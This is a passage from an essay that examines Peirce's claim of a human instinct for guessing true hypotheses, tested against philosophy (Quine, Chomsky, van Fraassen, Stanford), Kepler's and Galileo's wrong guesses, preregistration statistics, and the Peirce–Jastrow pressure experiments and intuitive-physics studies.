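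Both objections count against the bare claim that evolution made us good guessers. Someone who makes only that claim can count every success as proof of the instinct and excuse every failure by saying the skill was never useful. Peirce also did not show that good guessers had more surviving children, or that the ability runs in families.

But the version with the 1891 limit is compatible with fewer results, because it predicts where guesses should get worse. If people guessed correctly about atoms as readily as about falling stones, that would count against Peirce's explanation.

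But learning would produce much the same pattern, because people get more practice with stones than with atoms. To distinguish inheritance from learning, researchers need evidence from newborn animals or infants, or from tasks on which people have had equal practice. On Turrisi's point, a shared instinct could still explain why people in general do better than chance, while knowledge and talent explain why Galileo did better than his neighbours. Peirce needs an explanation like this because he relied so heavily on exceptional scientists.

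### Quine on similarity

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a similar explanation without Peirce's metaphysics. *Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) considers two puzzles about evidence. In Carl Hempel's puzzle, "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf ought to support the claim about ravens just as a black raven does. The other is Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue".

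Suppose we call a thing grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if the second hypothesis is true, emeralds first dug up in 2101 will be blue, and nobody takes that hypothesis seriously.

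In 1878 Peirce gave a real example of a similar problem. He took the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary: 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45. The difference between the two digits of each age leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Peirce found two more such patterns and said there were endless others. Yet we have no reason to expect the sixth poet's age at death to fit any of them.

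Peirce also observed that any two objects resemble each other exactly as much as any other two if we count all their properties. For example, if every possible selection from four rooms counts as a property, there are 16 properties, including one that no room has and one that all four have. Any two of the rooms, such as the pharmacy and the laundry, share four of these properties. An observer can find some rooms more alike than others only by giving some properties more weight.

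Quine thought that people are born with a sense of similarity which does this. To them, two green emeralds seem more alike than a green one and a blue one. He asked why our groupings match nature's regularities, but did not try to explain why nature has regularities at all. In a passage that the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he says that insofar as the inborn sense of similarity serves us well, it is "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". He joked that creatures that always generalized wrongly tended to die before they could reproduce. This explanation looks circular, because it uses science, which is itself knowledge, to explain knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he accepted the circularity.

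Natural selection alone does not solve Goodman's puzzle. A creature that expected emeralds to be grue would have had the same experiences and successes up to now as one that expected them to be green, because the two expectations do not diverge until 2100. The best reply is that selection works only on the brains that mutations produce, and mutations are more likely to produce a brain that sorts things by the light they reflect than one that also takes a distant date into account for no benefit. This explains why we expect emeralds to be green, but to show that we are right to expect it, Quine has to rely on what science has found out about emeralds.

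Quine also held that science moves away from the inborn sense of similarity. Chemists now group diamond with graphite because both are carbon, although they look nothing alike. In a comment below the post, the blogger suggests that we may inherit only a disposition to form a measure of similarity, rather than a fixed measure. Either way, people investigating an unfamiliar subject should expect to revise their sense of which things are alike.

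Some of the similarities that seem most obvious may not be inborn. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted that colour was a basic one. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), he points out that children are slow to learn colour words despite their parents' efforts, and that sharp differences of colour are especially typical of artificial objects. If he was right, people may be slow to suspect that a blue floor matters to the cart, even if it stands out clearly in a camera image.

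Artefacts raise a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines a natural kind as a grouping that does not depend on humans. Selection could have given our ancestors a feel for such groupings, but pharmacies belong together because of what people do in them. Quine's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a network trained on images of hospitals to group rooms as we do.

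### Chomsky on thoughts we may never have

In *Language and Mind* (1968), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared Peirce's abduction with the way children learn language. Children hear a limited and imperfect sample of speech, yet they arrive at a rich grammar. Chomsky explained this by proposing that inborn principles restrict the grammars a child can consider. If people also have an instinct for guessing scientific theories, it may restrict the theories they can think of.

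Peirce's pecking chick illustrates the restriction. In the 1903 passage, which Paavola quotes, he says the chick can think of pecking at something and eating it, "but has no faculty of thinking anything else". It finds the right idea at once because it has no others. People guess more flexibly, but they cannot favour every hypothesis. A person's probabilities of proposing each hypothesis next add up to one, so at most a hundred hypotheses can each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. If there are a trillion hypotheses, nearly all must have a far smaller chance.

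Chomsky goes further and suggests that the chance may be zero for some true theories. He points out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one where the correct path depends on prime numbers. Humans are animals too, so they may have similar limits. He distinguishes "problems", which are within our reach, from "mysteries", which are not. He also rejects the evolutionary explanation of scientific success and thinks we have been lucky where our theories match the world. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge* (1988), he grants that chimpanzees may fear snakes because those that did not fear them died, but says one can hardly explain the human ability to discover quantum theory in this way.

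Peirce could accept much of this, since his limit already implies that selection gave people no special readiness for the laws of atoms. He could also reply that people, unlike rats, can extend their thinking with writing and mathematics. Many people can calculate in ten-dimensional space, though nobody can picture it. Once somebody has thought of the features of the pharmacy, a computer can list every combination of them, including goals that combine seven features and that a person might never think of unaided.

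Peirce's other answer was to refuse to give up. Bellucci and Pietarinen quote him calling despair "insanity" in the late 1880s. He granted that some facts may never be explained, but said that experience can never give us reason to think that any given fact is one of them. This is good advice for an investigator, but it does not refute Chomsky, because a question that no one has managed to answer may need one more guess or may have an answer that no human being will think of.

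### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen points out that even if scientists are good at judging hypotheses, they can choose only among those they have thought of. The best of these may be merely the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, we must already believe that the truth is probably among the hypotheses considered.

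Van Fraassen rejects the reply that evolution justifies that belief by giving us an instinct that tends to put the truth among the hypotheses we consider. Selection may have favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, but a new theory is not more likely to be true merely because creatures with those traits thought of it. The objection is strongest for subjects least like anything our ancestors dealt with, as we would expect from the limit Peirce himself placed on the instinct.

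Peirce's claim is more modest than the one van Fraassen attacks, since he treated a good explanation only as something worth testing. But testing does not remove the difficulty altogether. Suppose investigators list twenty possible goals for a network, and that the chance of the true goal being among them is one in ten. If it is there, their tests single it out. If it isn't, there is still a one-in-four chance that exactly one false goal passes every test. The probability that a lone survivor is the true goal is then

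0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ 0.31

If the list had a 50% chance of containing the truth, the same tests would give a probability of 0.8. So the value of the tests depends heavily on how good people are at thinking of hypotheses. Harder tests would also help, because they would rule out more false goals.

The philosopher Peter Lipton gave perhaps the best reply to van Fraassen in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993). Scientists use background theories to rank hypotheses, so if those theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable too. Anyone who grants that scientists rank hypotheses well must therefore also grant that their background theories are close to the truth. Since scientists had to think of those theories themselves, scientists cannot be hopeless at producing true hypotheses.

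Lipton's argument works best in established sciences, which have a long record of successful theories. In a new field, people may have few reliable background theories and no evidence that they are good at ranking hypotheses. Peirce did not think reasoning about the mind's origins could settle how widely its instincts apply. In a manuscript from October 1909, which Bellucci and Pietarinen regard as his strongest case for abduction, he assumed that some natural impulses to believe agree with the nature of things, and said that "the only question is how far that conformity extends". He proposed to find out by taking one guess after another and testing each against as many of its consequences as an investigator could conveniently check.

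## What the history of science shows

Peirce thought this sampling could start from the centuries of guessing and testing that scientists had already done. In a related manuscript that Bellucci and Pietarinen quote, he wrote that the history of modern science supplies so many intelligent hypotheses that a student of it "must be blind not to see" the mind's power to divine the truth.

Peirce also knew what a proper sample looks like. In *Kinds of Reasoning*, from about 1896, he imagines judging a ship's cargo of coffee by examining perhaps a hundred beans, taken from the top, middle and bottom of bags in every part of the hold. He says such reasoning can only find the value of a ratio. For the guessing instinct, that is the ratio of true guesses to all guesses, so the sample has to include the wrong ones. Peirce never drew such a sample from the history of science. He relied on a few masters,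 above all Kepler and Galileo.

### Is the test circular?

K. T. Fann, who wrote the only book-length study of Peirce's theory of abduction, objected in 1970 that Peirce's justification of abduction is circular. The idea that the mind has an affinity with nature is itself a hypothesis that people can reach only by abduction, so they cannot use it to show that abduction is valid.

In 1910 Peirce described his argument from history as "itself retroductive" and warned against begging the question. The argument has the three-line form of any abduction: scientists' guesses turn out true surprisingly often; if abduction were a valid way of reasoning, this would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that abduction is valid. He called the argument one of the supports for his doctrine, "though by no means the principal support".

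Bellucci and Pietarinen accept that the argument is circular but deny that the circle is vicious. One of their two reasons rests on Peirce's view, held from 1865 onwards, that deduction, induction and abduction are the only kinds of reasoning and that none reduces to another. If so, any justification of abduction must use abduction, since otherwise abduction would reduce to another kind of reasoning. But this shows only that a non-circular justification is impossible. Someone who reads tea leaves could equally claim that the practice reduces to nothing else, and use the leaves to decide whether to trust it.

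Their other reason is better. The hypothesis that people can guess the truth is only the first step of an inquiry. Investigators must then test it by induction, like any other hypothesis, and the history of science provides the test. Tea-leaf reading would fail this kind of test because its predictions would not come true, and Peirce's instinct could fail in the same way.

Judging the guesses is harder, because historians can call a past guess true only by comparing it with present science, which people also built from guesses. Peirce's own example of an abduction, in his Harvard lectures of 1865, was that light consists of waves in the ether, an invisible substance supposed to fill space. He would have counted this as a success, but physicists gave up the ether early in the twentieth century. A safer test is whether a guess led to predictions that still hold. Kepler's orbit for Mars passes,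 since it still gives the planet's position closely.

### How many guesses Kepler needed

Kepler is an unusually useful case because he published many of his failures. He worked on Mars from 1601 to 1605, using the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. Peirce called the result "the greatest piece of Retroductive reasoning ever performed".

Astronomers before Kepler described each planet's motion with a circle or a combination of circles. The centre of the main circle lay slightly to one side of the body the planet went round. The equant, a point on the other side of the centre, was where the planet would seem to turn at a steady rate. Before changing any of this, Kepler guessed that the Sun had something to do with making the planets move. He therefore measured Mars's motion from the Sun itself instead of from the imaginary average position of the Sun that earlier astronomers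 had used. Peirce says that this guess, "vague as it was", gave Kepler a great deal of work and affected everything he did later.

Kepler then went through at least six orbits:

1. A circle with an equant, where the calculation could place the centre anywhere between the equant and the Sun. Kepler fitted it to four observations by some seventy rounds of trial and error. It gave the right directions for Mars to within about two arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) when the planet stood opposite the Sun, but it gave the wrong distances.
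2. A circle with its centre exactly halfway between the Sun and the equant. The distances improved, but the directions were now wrong by up to eight arcminutes.
3. A circle without an equant, on which the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This was also wrong by about eight arcminutes.
4. An egg-shaped oval inside the circle, which was wrong by nearly as much.
5. An orbit with "puffy cheeks", which Kepler reached by misapplying a correct rule for Mars's distance from the Sun.
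6. An ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

Eight arcminutes is about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Peirce points out that only Brahe's observations were good enough to show that so small a difference was an error.

We can work out where these errors come from. Let e be the distance between the Sun and the centre of the orbit, as a fraction of the orbit's radius. For Mars it is about 0.093. Let M be the angle Mars would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun if it moved at a steady rate. Leaving out terms in e³ and smaller, the second, third, fourth and sixth orbits all put Mars at an angle of

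M + 2e sin M + k·e² sin 2M

from its closest approach, as seen from the Sun. They differ only in k, which is 1 for the circle with the equant, 3/2 for the circle with equal areas, about 1 for the oval and 5/4 for the ellipse. Each of the three failures therefore differs from the ellipse by a quarter of e², which is 0.0022 radians or about seven and a half arcminutes. When M is 45 degrees, the circle with equal areas puts Mars too far ahead by this amount, and the oval leaves it as far behind.

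The oval was wrong by as much as the circle, but in the opposite direction, and Kepler noticed that the truth must lie midway between them. Anyone who averaged the two would have arrived at a curve very close to the ellipse, without any feeling for how planets move. They would have used the errors in earlier guesses to find the answer, as the person guessing a twelve-digit number did.

Kepler's own account suggests that a flash of recognition may have played some part. His oval was too narrow, and the correct orbit had to be narrower than the circle by 429 parts in 100,000. He happened to remember that 1.00429 is the secant of 5°18′, the largest angle between the lines from Mars to the Sun and from Mars to the centre of its orbit. He wrote that it was like waking from sleep. The coincidence gave him the rule for Mars's distance, which taking the midpoint between the circle and the oval would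 not have done. However, only someone who had spent years with these numbers could have noticed it, so it is also a good example of expertise.

Six orbits are well within the dozen guesses Peirce allowed a physicist. But the number would be much higher if it included the seventy rounds of calculation or the different versions of the oval. Kepler also chose which failures to describe. Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes, points out that he wrote the book as if he were presenting his research in sequence, but that James Voelkel's study of the manuscripts showed the research took a different course.

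Peirce's retelling in *Kinds of Reasoning* is even shorter. In it, Kepler finds that the planet moves too fast at the sides of its orbit, proves that the orbit must be compressed, and finally reaches the right curve. Peirce mentions neither the egg nor the puffy cheeks. He also says that Kepler's theory was correct to within eight arcminutes at every stage, though he has just called the first version "totally irreconcilable" with observations of Mars far from opposition.

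Peirce was right, however, that Kepler always had a sound reason for the particular change he made to his theory. This weakens the case for instinct. If each failure gave Kepler a good reason for his next guess, the short list of failures reflects how much he learned from them as well as how well he guessed.

Kepler was uncertain about the ellipse when he first thought of it. Peirce says in a 1902 manuscript, transcribed by FromThePage, that the fit with Mars's observed longitudes only inclined Kepler to test the ellipse against the planet's latitudes and parallaxes. Eighty years after Kepler had the idea, Newton still said that he had merely guessed the orbit was an ellipse.

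Kepler guessed less well about other things. He never found the law of refraction, despite eleven attempts, and in 1596 he proposed that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, fix the distances between the planets. He also wrongly guessed that the rotating Sun sweeps the planets round and pulls and pushes them magnetically. Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* includes a question for students about how far his "false physical explanations" affected the evidence for his laws. His vaguer guess, that the Sun was responsible for the planets' motion, was correct. A vague guess covers many detailed hypotheses at once, so it needs fewer bits of guidance.

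### Galileo's wrong guesses

Galileo made at least two wrong guesses about falling bodies, the problem he is most famous for, though Peirce praised him in *Guessing* for needing so few. Around 1590 he thought a falling body soon settles to a steady speed that depends on its density compared with that of the air or water around it. In 1604 he wrote to his friend Paolo Sarpi that a falling body's speed grows in proportion to the distance it has fallen, when in fact it grows in proportion to the time it has been falling.

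Galileo's 1604 guess that a falling body's speed is proportional to the distance it has fallen cannot be right for a body that starts from rest. Under this rule, the body would take as long to fall from one metre to two metres as from half a metre to one metre, because it would cover twice the distance at twice the speed. The stretch from a quarter of a metre to half a metre would take the same time again, and so on down. The first metre contains infinitely many of these stretches, so the body would never finish falling through it.

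By 1604 Galileo had the correct rule that distance grows with the square of the time, but he thought he had derived it from the false principle that speed grows in proportion to distance. He later corrected the principle, and a character in his *Two New Sciences* (1638) mentions that the author had believed the false version for a while. Peirce's remark about few wrong guesses is therefore fair if it concerns only the number of wrong guesses. But once Galileo was asking what speed grows in proportion to, the two obvious candidates were time and distance, and choosing between them at random would have done as well.

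Galileo told Sarpi that the false principle seemed natural and evident, and Descartes made the same mistake about fifteen years later. Peirce took Galileo to recommend the "facile and natural" hypothesis. In this case that kind of hypothesis was false, even though falling bodies are as close as anything to the phenomena that Peirce thought had shaped our minds.

Galileo was further from the truth about the tides, which he attributed to the movements of the Earth. Tufts University notes that he criticized Kepler in print for suggesting that the Moon governs them.

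### Why famous successes mislead

Galileo and Kepler are famous because they succeeded, so we cannot use their record to estimate how often scientists succeed. Suppose a thousand people each work on a different problem, every guess has a 5% chance of being right, and everyone gives up after three wrong guesses. About 143 of them will find the answer. If historians write only about those people, the average number of guesses in their histories will be just under two. But someone who kept guessing until they were right would need an average of twenty.

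A 5% chance of guessing right can still be far better than random, so the thousand people aren't necessarily guessing blindly. But we can't tell from the histories how much better than random they do, because the 857 failures are missing. The histories are like a sample of coffee from Peirce's ship taken only from bags that somebody had already picked out for display.

The same bias appears within a single career. Historians study Newton's work on gravity much more than his years of alchemy, and Kepler wrote about the foundations of astrology while he was working on Mars. Peirce introduced a further bias in 1910 when he wrote that only a small proportion of "good" retroductions had turned out to be quite false, because people are more likely to call a hypothesis good if it has survived.

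### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, drew a much less hopeful conclusion from history than Peirce did. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives to their theories that the evidence at the time supported about as well, and that later scientists came to accept. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too, at least when they theorize about things nobody can observe directly. His cases give historical support to van Fraassen's worry that the best theory we have may only be the best of a bad lot.

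Several of Stanford's cases come from theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed a hypothesis he called pangenesis, in which every part of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into similar parts in the offspring. This explained why children resemble their parents. If a girl had her grandmother's red hair but her mother's hair was brown, the explanation was that the grandmother's gemmules had lain dormant in the mother. Pangenesis also explained how a change during a parent's life could affect the child, as Darwin and most of his contemporaries believed it could.

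Darwin took it for granted that the parent's body produces whatever makes the child's body similar. But parent and child could also resemble each other because the same hereditary material produced them both. This material passes from one generation to the next through the reproductive cells, so a child can inherit a grandmother's red hair even though the mother's body did not produce the material responsible. Stanford argues that Darwin never thought of this possibility, and had trouble grasping it even when his cousin Francis Galton proposed a version in the 1870s.

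Galton had first tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours. If the blood carried gemmules, the rabbits' young should have shown signs of the other breed, but they did not. Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood. The experiment made his hypothesis less attractive without suggesting another to him.

August Weismann went further than Galton in separating the hereditary material from the body. He supposed that as an embryo grows, its cells divide up this material, so that a muscle cell ends up with only the part for muscle. Stanford argues that Weismann too failed to think of an alternative, the one biologists now accept, in which nearly every cell keeps the full set and uses only some of it.

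One reply is that Darwin's evidence favored pangenesis. He believed that changes during a parent's life affect the child, and pangenesis explains such effects much more easily than a common source does. So he may have had some reason to pursue pangenesis, though this does not show that he considered the alternative.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that the same history can be read more favorably, because somebody did eventually think of each missing theory. In this case, Galton took only a few years. One person's blind spot is less serious if the question is whether a whole scientific community can find the truth. This reply fits Peirce's claim, which was only that the mind will reach the truth in a finite number of guesses. It is less useful to investigators who need the right hypothesis soon.

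Ludwig Fahrbach, another philosopher, objects that scientists have done most of their work since about 1950, so nineteenth-century cases represent only a small, early part of science. Today there are also far more scientists to think of alternatives. Stanford answered in later work that the way institutions now fund and review research makes scientists more conservative about theory, so having more of them may help less than one would expect.

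A third reply, from Anjan Chakravartty and others, is that parts of old theories often survive. Darwin was right that particles of some kind carry heredity but wrong that they travel to the reproductive organs from the rest of the body. Kepler was right that planets move in ellipses but wrong that magnetism drives them. But it is difficult to tell in advance which parts of a theory will last, and Darwin could hardly have known which parts of his would.

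Stanford's cases, like Peirce's, are a selected sample. Peirce looked for people who had made discoveries, and Stanford looked for theories whose supporters had missed something. Stanford's cases show that able scientists can all share an assumption without noticing it, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Counting ordinary hypotheses

Psychologists have recently come closer to a fair sample by counting hypotheses that scientists recorded before they knew the results. They often use Registered Reports, in which researchers send a journal their hypothesis and their plan for testing it. The journal decides whether to publish before anyone collects the data, so failed hypotheses get published as easily as successful ones.

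Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports in psychology that they found up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that researchers and journals prefer to publish positive results, and flexible methods of analysis produce false positives.

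The two groups also differed in other ways. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, points out that Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis" and did not match them to the Registered Reports by journal or topic. She matched the two groups and counted every hypothesis she could identify in 140 Registered Reports and 241 ordinary papers from psychology, health and related fields. The gap in her sample was smaller but still large.

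Two counts from 2026 cover other fields. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers published in 2024 and found a much smaller gap. For most of the preregistered studies in their sample, the researchers had only filed a plan in advance, without the safeguards of a Registered Report. Of the 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 had filed a different one or none, so the researchers may have made many of these "predictions" after seeing the results.

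Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, looked at parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers. They used a registry whose managers check each plan closely and do not let researchers withdraw it once testing has begun.

| Count | What the percentages measure | Registered in advance | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Papers whose first hypothesis had support | 44% | 96% |
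| O'Mahony | Average share of a paper's hypotheses with full support | 35% | 62% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Papers with full support for their hypotheses | 45% | 57% |
| Wiseman and Watt | All hypotheses with support | 16% | 47% |

If psychic powers do not exist, the result from parapsychology shows that nearly half the hypotheses in an ordinary scientific literature can have published support although none of them is true. Even the 16% is more than chance should produce. Wiseman and Watt suggest that some of the experiments may have had other faults, such as poor randomization, and not all the registered studies had reported results.

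Wiseman and Watt mention a count in psychology that found no gap, with about 68% of findings positive whether or not the researchers had preregistered the study. Researchers also choose whether to preregister, and they may be more likely to do so when they doubt a hypothesis. The 44% could therefore be too low for psychology as a whole.

Replications provide a rough check. Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and many colleagues repeated the tests behind 274 positive claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and 151 (55%) held up. If published papers report support for 96% of first hypotheses, and 55% of such claims hold up when retested, about 53% of the hypotheses would have reliable support. This is much closer to 44% than to 96%, although the two samples cover different papers.

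Most of these hypotheses are easy to state and have few rivals, so a success rate of 44% is less impressive than it sounds beside Peirce's claim that a guesser with the instinct may be wrong more often than right. A typical hypothesis predicts that one group will score higher than another, and there are only three possible results: higher, lower or no clear difference. Even someone who was always right would have only log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of guidance. Someone who is right 44% of the time has log₂(3 × 0.44), or about 0.4 bits, far short of the 33 bits in Peirce's argument.

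Even the 0.4 bits may not come from good guessing. If 88% of the comparisons produced a clear difference, a person who predicted the direction by tossing a coin would also be right 44% of the time. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the results clearly contradicted the prediction, but the other 56% combines those cases with results that showed no clear difference. A prediction that one group will score higher can also come true for reasons its author never thought of, so predicting reliably does not necessarily mean guessing the explanation.

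## Experiments on guessing about physical things and hidden rules

A laboratory experiment avoids the selection bias in the history of discovery, because the experimenter knows the right answer beforehand and can record wrong guesses as well as right ones. Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow ran such an experiment between December 1883 and the following spring. More than twenty years later, in *Guessing*, Peirce used it to support his belief in a guessing instinct.

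### The pressure experiments

Peirce and Jastrow were originally testing a claim by Gustav Fechner, a German founder of experimental psychology, that people cannot tell two sensations apart when the difference between them falls below a certain threshold. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), they reasoned that if Fechner was right, a person who had to choose between two such sensations would be wrong half the time. If there was no threshold, and only small random errors disturbed the senses, the person would be right more often than wrong, however slight the difference.

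They adapted a post-office scale for the purpose. The subject rested a fingertip against the end of the scale's beam, and a kilogram in the pan pressed the beam against it with a quarter of its weight. An operator behind a screen could lower a smaller pan, holding an extra weight, onto the first. The small pan hung from a rubber thread and landed on flannel, so it made no noise or jolt, and a rubber cap on the beam kept the finger from feeling cold metal. Each trial went as follows:

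1. The operator looked at the next card in a shuffled pack of 25. Its colour determined whether he would add the extra weight and then remove it, or start with the extra weight on, remove it and put it back.
2. The subject felt the first pressure and said "change", felt the second and said "change" again, and then felt the first pressure once more.
3. The subject said which way the pressure had changed, even if he had no idea, and rated his confidence from 0 to 3.
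4. The operator laid the card face up if the answer was right and face down if it was wrong, turning it so that holes punched in one corner recorded the confidence.

Each pack had 12 cards of one colour and 13 of the other. Because the cards determined the choice, the subject could not succeed by guessing what the operator was likely to do. Cristalli and Jackson (2023), in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*, describe this as the first experiment to thoroughly use both randomization and blinding (keeping the subject ignorant of what the operator is doing).

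A confidence of 3 was as strong as anyone would have about such sensations. A confidence of 0 meant that the subject had no preference for either answer, so that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Both men gave this rating to more than half of their answers, and most of those answers were right:

| Subject and extra weights | All trials | Trials at zero confidence | Right at zero confidence |
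|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce: 15, 30 and 60 grams | 1,125 | 706 | 436 (62%) |
| Jastrow: 15, 30 and 60 grams | 1,975 | 1,123 | 783 (70%) |
| Jastrow: 5, 10 and 20 grams | 1,675 | 1,560 | 1,038 (67%) |

Peirce wrote *Guessing* without this record in front of him. He recalled nearly a thousand answers given with zero confidence, about three in five of them right. The paper reports 3,389 such answers, two in three of them right. His recollection fits his own trials better than it fits Jastrow's, and it understates the result.

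Luck cannot explain even the weaker version. A thousand coin tosses should give about 500 heads, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. Six hundred heads is more than six standard deviations above that, which happens by chance less than once in a billion attempts. Peirce's own 436 right answers are also about six standard deviations above the 353 expected by chance, and the total for both men is 19 standard deviations above the number expected.

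Card counting is a more serious possibility. Peirce and Jastrow noticed that in Jastrow's later trials the number of errors per set was suspiciously steady. They attributed this partly to an "unconscious habit" of remembering how many changes of each kind had already occurred and answering accordingly. A subject with a perfect memory who was told the right answer after every trial could be right about 60% of the time without feeling anything, by always naming the kind of change with more cards left. But Peirce says that the subject never learned whether he was right, so he could count only the changes he had felt. Counting therefore probably explains little of the result, though nobody can now determine exactly how much.

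The experiment is much weaker evidence for the instinct that finds scientific theories. Someone who chooses correctly between two answers 60% of the time has log₂(2 × 0.6), or about 0.26, bits of guidance, and the two-thirds success rate in the full record raises this only to 0.41. Peirce's argument from the history of science needs about 33 bits. The subject also didn't have to come up with the possible answers, because he knew both before the trial began. At most, the experiment shows that people can use evidence they don't notice to choose between hypotheses they already have.

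*Guessing* also offers a reason why the answers were right. Peirce thought that straining to feel a difference hindered the subject, and that once the subject gave up and named an answer at random, his "perfect unconsciousness greatly increased his power of discrimination". The results give this little support. Peirce was right in 62% of his answers at zero confidence, but in 82% at a confidence of 1, 90% at 2 and 97% at 3. Trials that left him with no confidence were presumably harder, so the comparison doesn't refute him, but he would have needed a different experiment to show that giving up helped.

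Cristalli and Jackson rebuilt the apparatus from a 1912 postal scale, guided by an illustration in an 1890s textbook, and each recorded 300 trials on themselves. They too did better than chance when they felt they were guessing. However, they had only 200 trials for each weight and did not test whether their result for the smallest, 15 grams, was statistically significant. For comparison, 200 coin tosses can by chance give anywhere from about 43% to 57% heads.

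### Whether the subjects felt nothing

Peirce and Jastrow took a report of zero confidence to mean only that the subject had noticed no preference when he attended to his feelings as closely as he conveniently could, not that he had felt nothing. They also admitted that the scale shifted. When Jastrow changed to the lighter weights, his judgments became more accurate but his confidence fell, and the share of answers he marked zero rose from 57% to 93%. They thought this was because he no longer had the feel of a 60-gram difference fresh in his memory. He could therefore have given a 0 in the spring to a faint sensation he would have marked as 1 in the winter.

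Later psychologists made this a general objection. According to *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), Charles Eriksen argued in 1960 that such reports may show how strong a feeling has to be before someone will mention it, rather than whether the person has it.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, adds a statistical objection. He identifies the pressure experiments as the first to pick out "unaware" trials after the event, and argues that this method can create the appearance of unconscious perception where there is none. In an invented example, a subject consciously feels the difference in 40 trials out of 100 and always answers those correctly. In the other 60 he feels nothing and is right in 30. If he mistakenly marks half of the 40 as zero confidence, he will have 80 trials at zero and be right in 50 of them, or 62.5%. This is almost exactly Peirce's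 rate, even though every right answer came from conscious feeling or luck.

Shanks points out that Boris Sidis avoided this error in the 1890s by placing people so far from a card that they could not consciously make out the character on it in any trial. They still named the characters much more often than expected by chance. But they did see a blurred spot, and its shape could have been a conscious clue.

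Recent experiments replace the confidence scale with a bet. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) showed nine people two brief displays per trial, only one of which contained a striped patch. The participants had to say which way the patch tilted in each display, then bet on the answer they trusted more. As soon as they could name the tilt better than chance, they could also tell which answer to bet on. If they had perceived the tilt unconsciously, they should have named it better than chance while betting at random.

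This test may have been too strict, because someone could notice that a patch had appeared without being aware of its tilt. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) therefore showed a pair of lines in both displays and shifted one line sideways in only one of the displays. They found some evidence that people perceived the shift without awareness, but it was not conclusive.

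The dispute matters more to theories of consciousness than to Peirce's instinct, because the subjects' answers were better than they believed whether they felt the pressure faintly or not at all. Someone with a hunch about a question with two possible answers may therefore do better to follow it than to dismiss it, at least when the senses supply some evidence.

### Where the ball goes

Peirce's main example of a natural guess about physical things was that a body moves in a straight line when no force acts on it. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) tested something very close to this in *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces*. They showed college students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The ball should go straight, because the tube's wall no longer pushes it sideways, but many students drew a path that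 kept curving.

This result is awkward for Peirce. The students had spent their lives among moving objects, and most people find the straight line the simplest curve. Yet they preferred a law in which a body keeps moving as it has been, even along a curve.

*Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) points out, however, that in many of the classic studies, a majority or plurality of participants gave answers consistent with Newton's laws. The errors attracted attention because they were striking and followed a pattern.

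People also do better when the task is closer to everyday life. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found that adults judged the curved-tube problem better when they saw the ball moving than when they saw still pictures. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people made the usual mistake about the tube but were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of it. According to *Tangled Physics* (2024), people make large errors when they draw the path of a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum, but are much more accurate when they move a cup to catch it in an animation.

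*Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (2023) explains that psychologists used to think everyday experience gives people a false picture of the physical world. Some now argue that experience teaches people correctly, and that abstract, unrealistic tasks caused many of the errors in early studies. But realistic tasks don't remove every difficulty. *Tangled Physics* reports that people find it hard to reason intuitively about the physics of knots, even though most have tied them since childhood.

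The abstract tasks may be a fairer test of Peirce's guessing instinct, because a physicist has to state an idea in order to work out its consequences. A person can catch a ball by predicting its path accurately without proposing a law, and can pick the natural path out of several animations just by recognising it. If people's hands and eyes respond to a ball correctly while their stated theory of it is wrong, they are not using what they have learned from moving objects in the hypotheses they propose.

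The belief in curved motion looks more like a theory that children form from experience, and that some later give up, than an inborn one. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. Preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the students, and school-age children did worse. If the belief were simply inborn, the youngest children should have been at least as likely as the school-age children to show it.

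### Testing the wrong numbers

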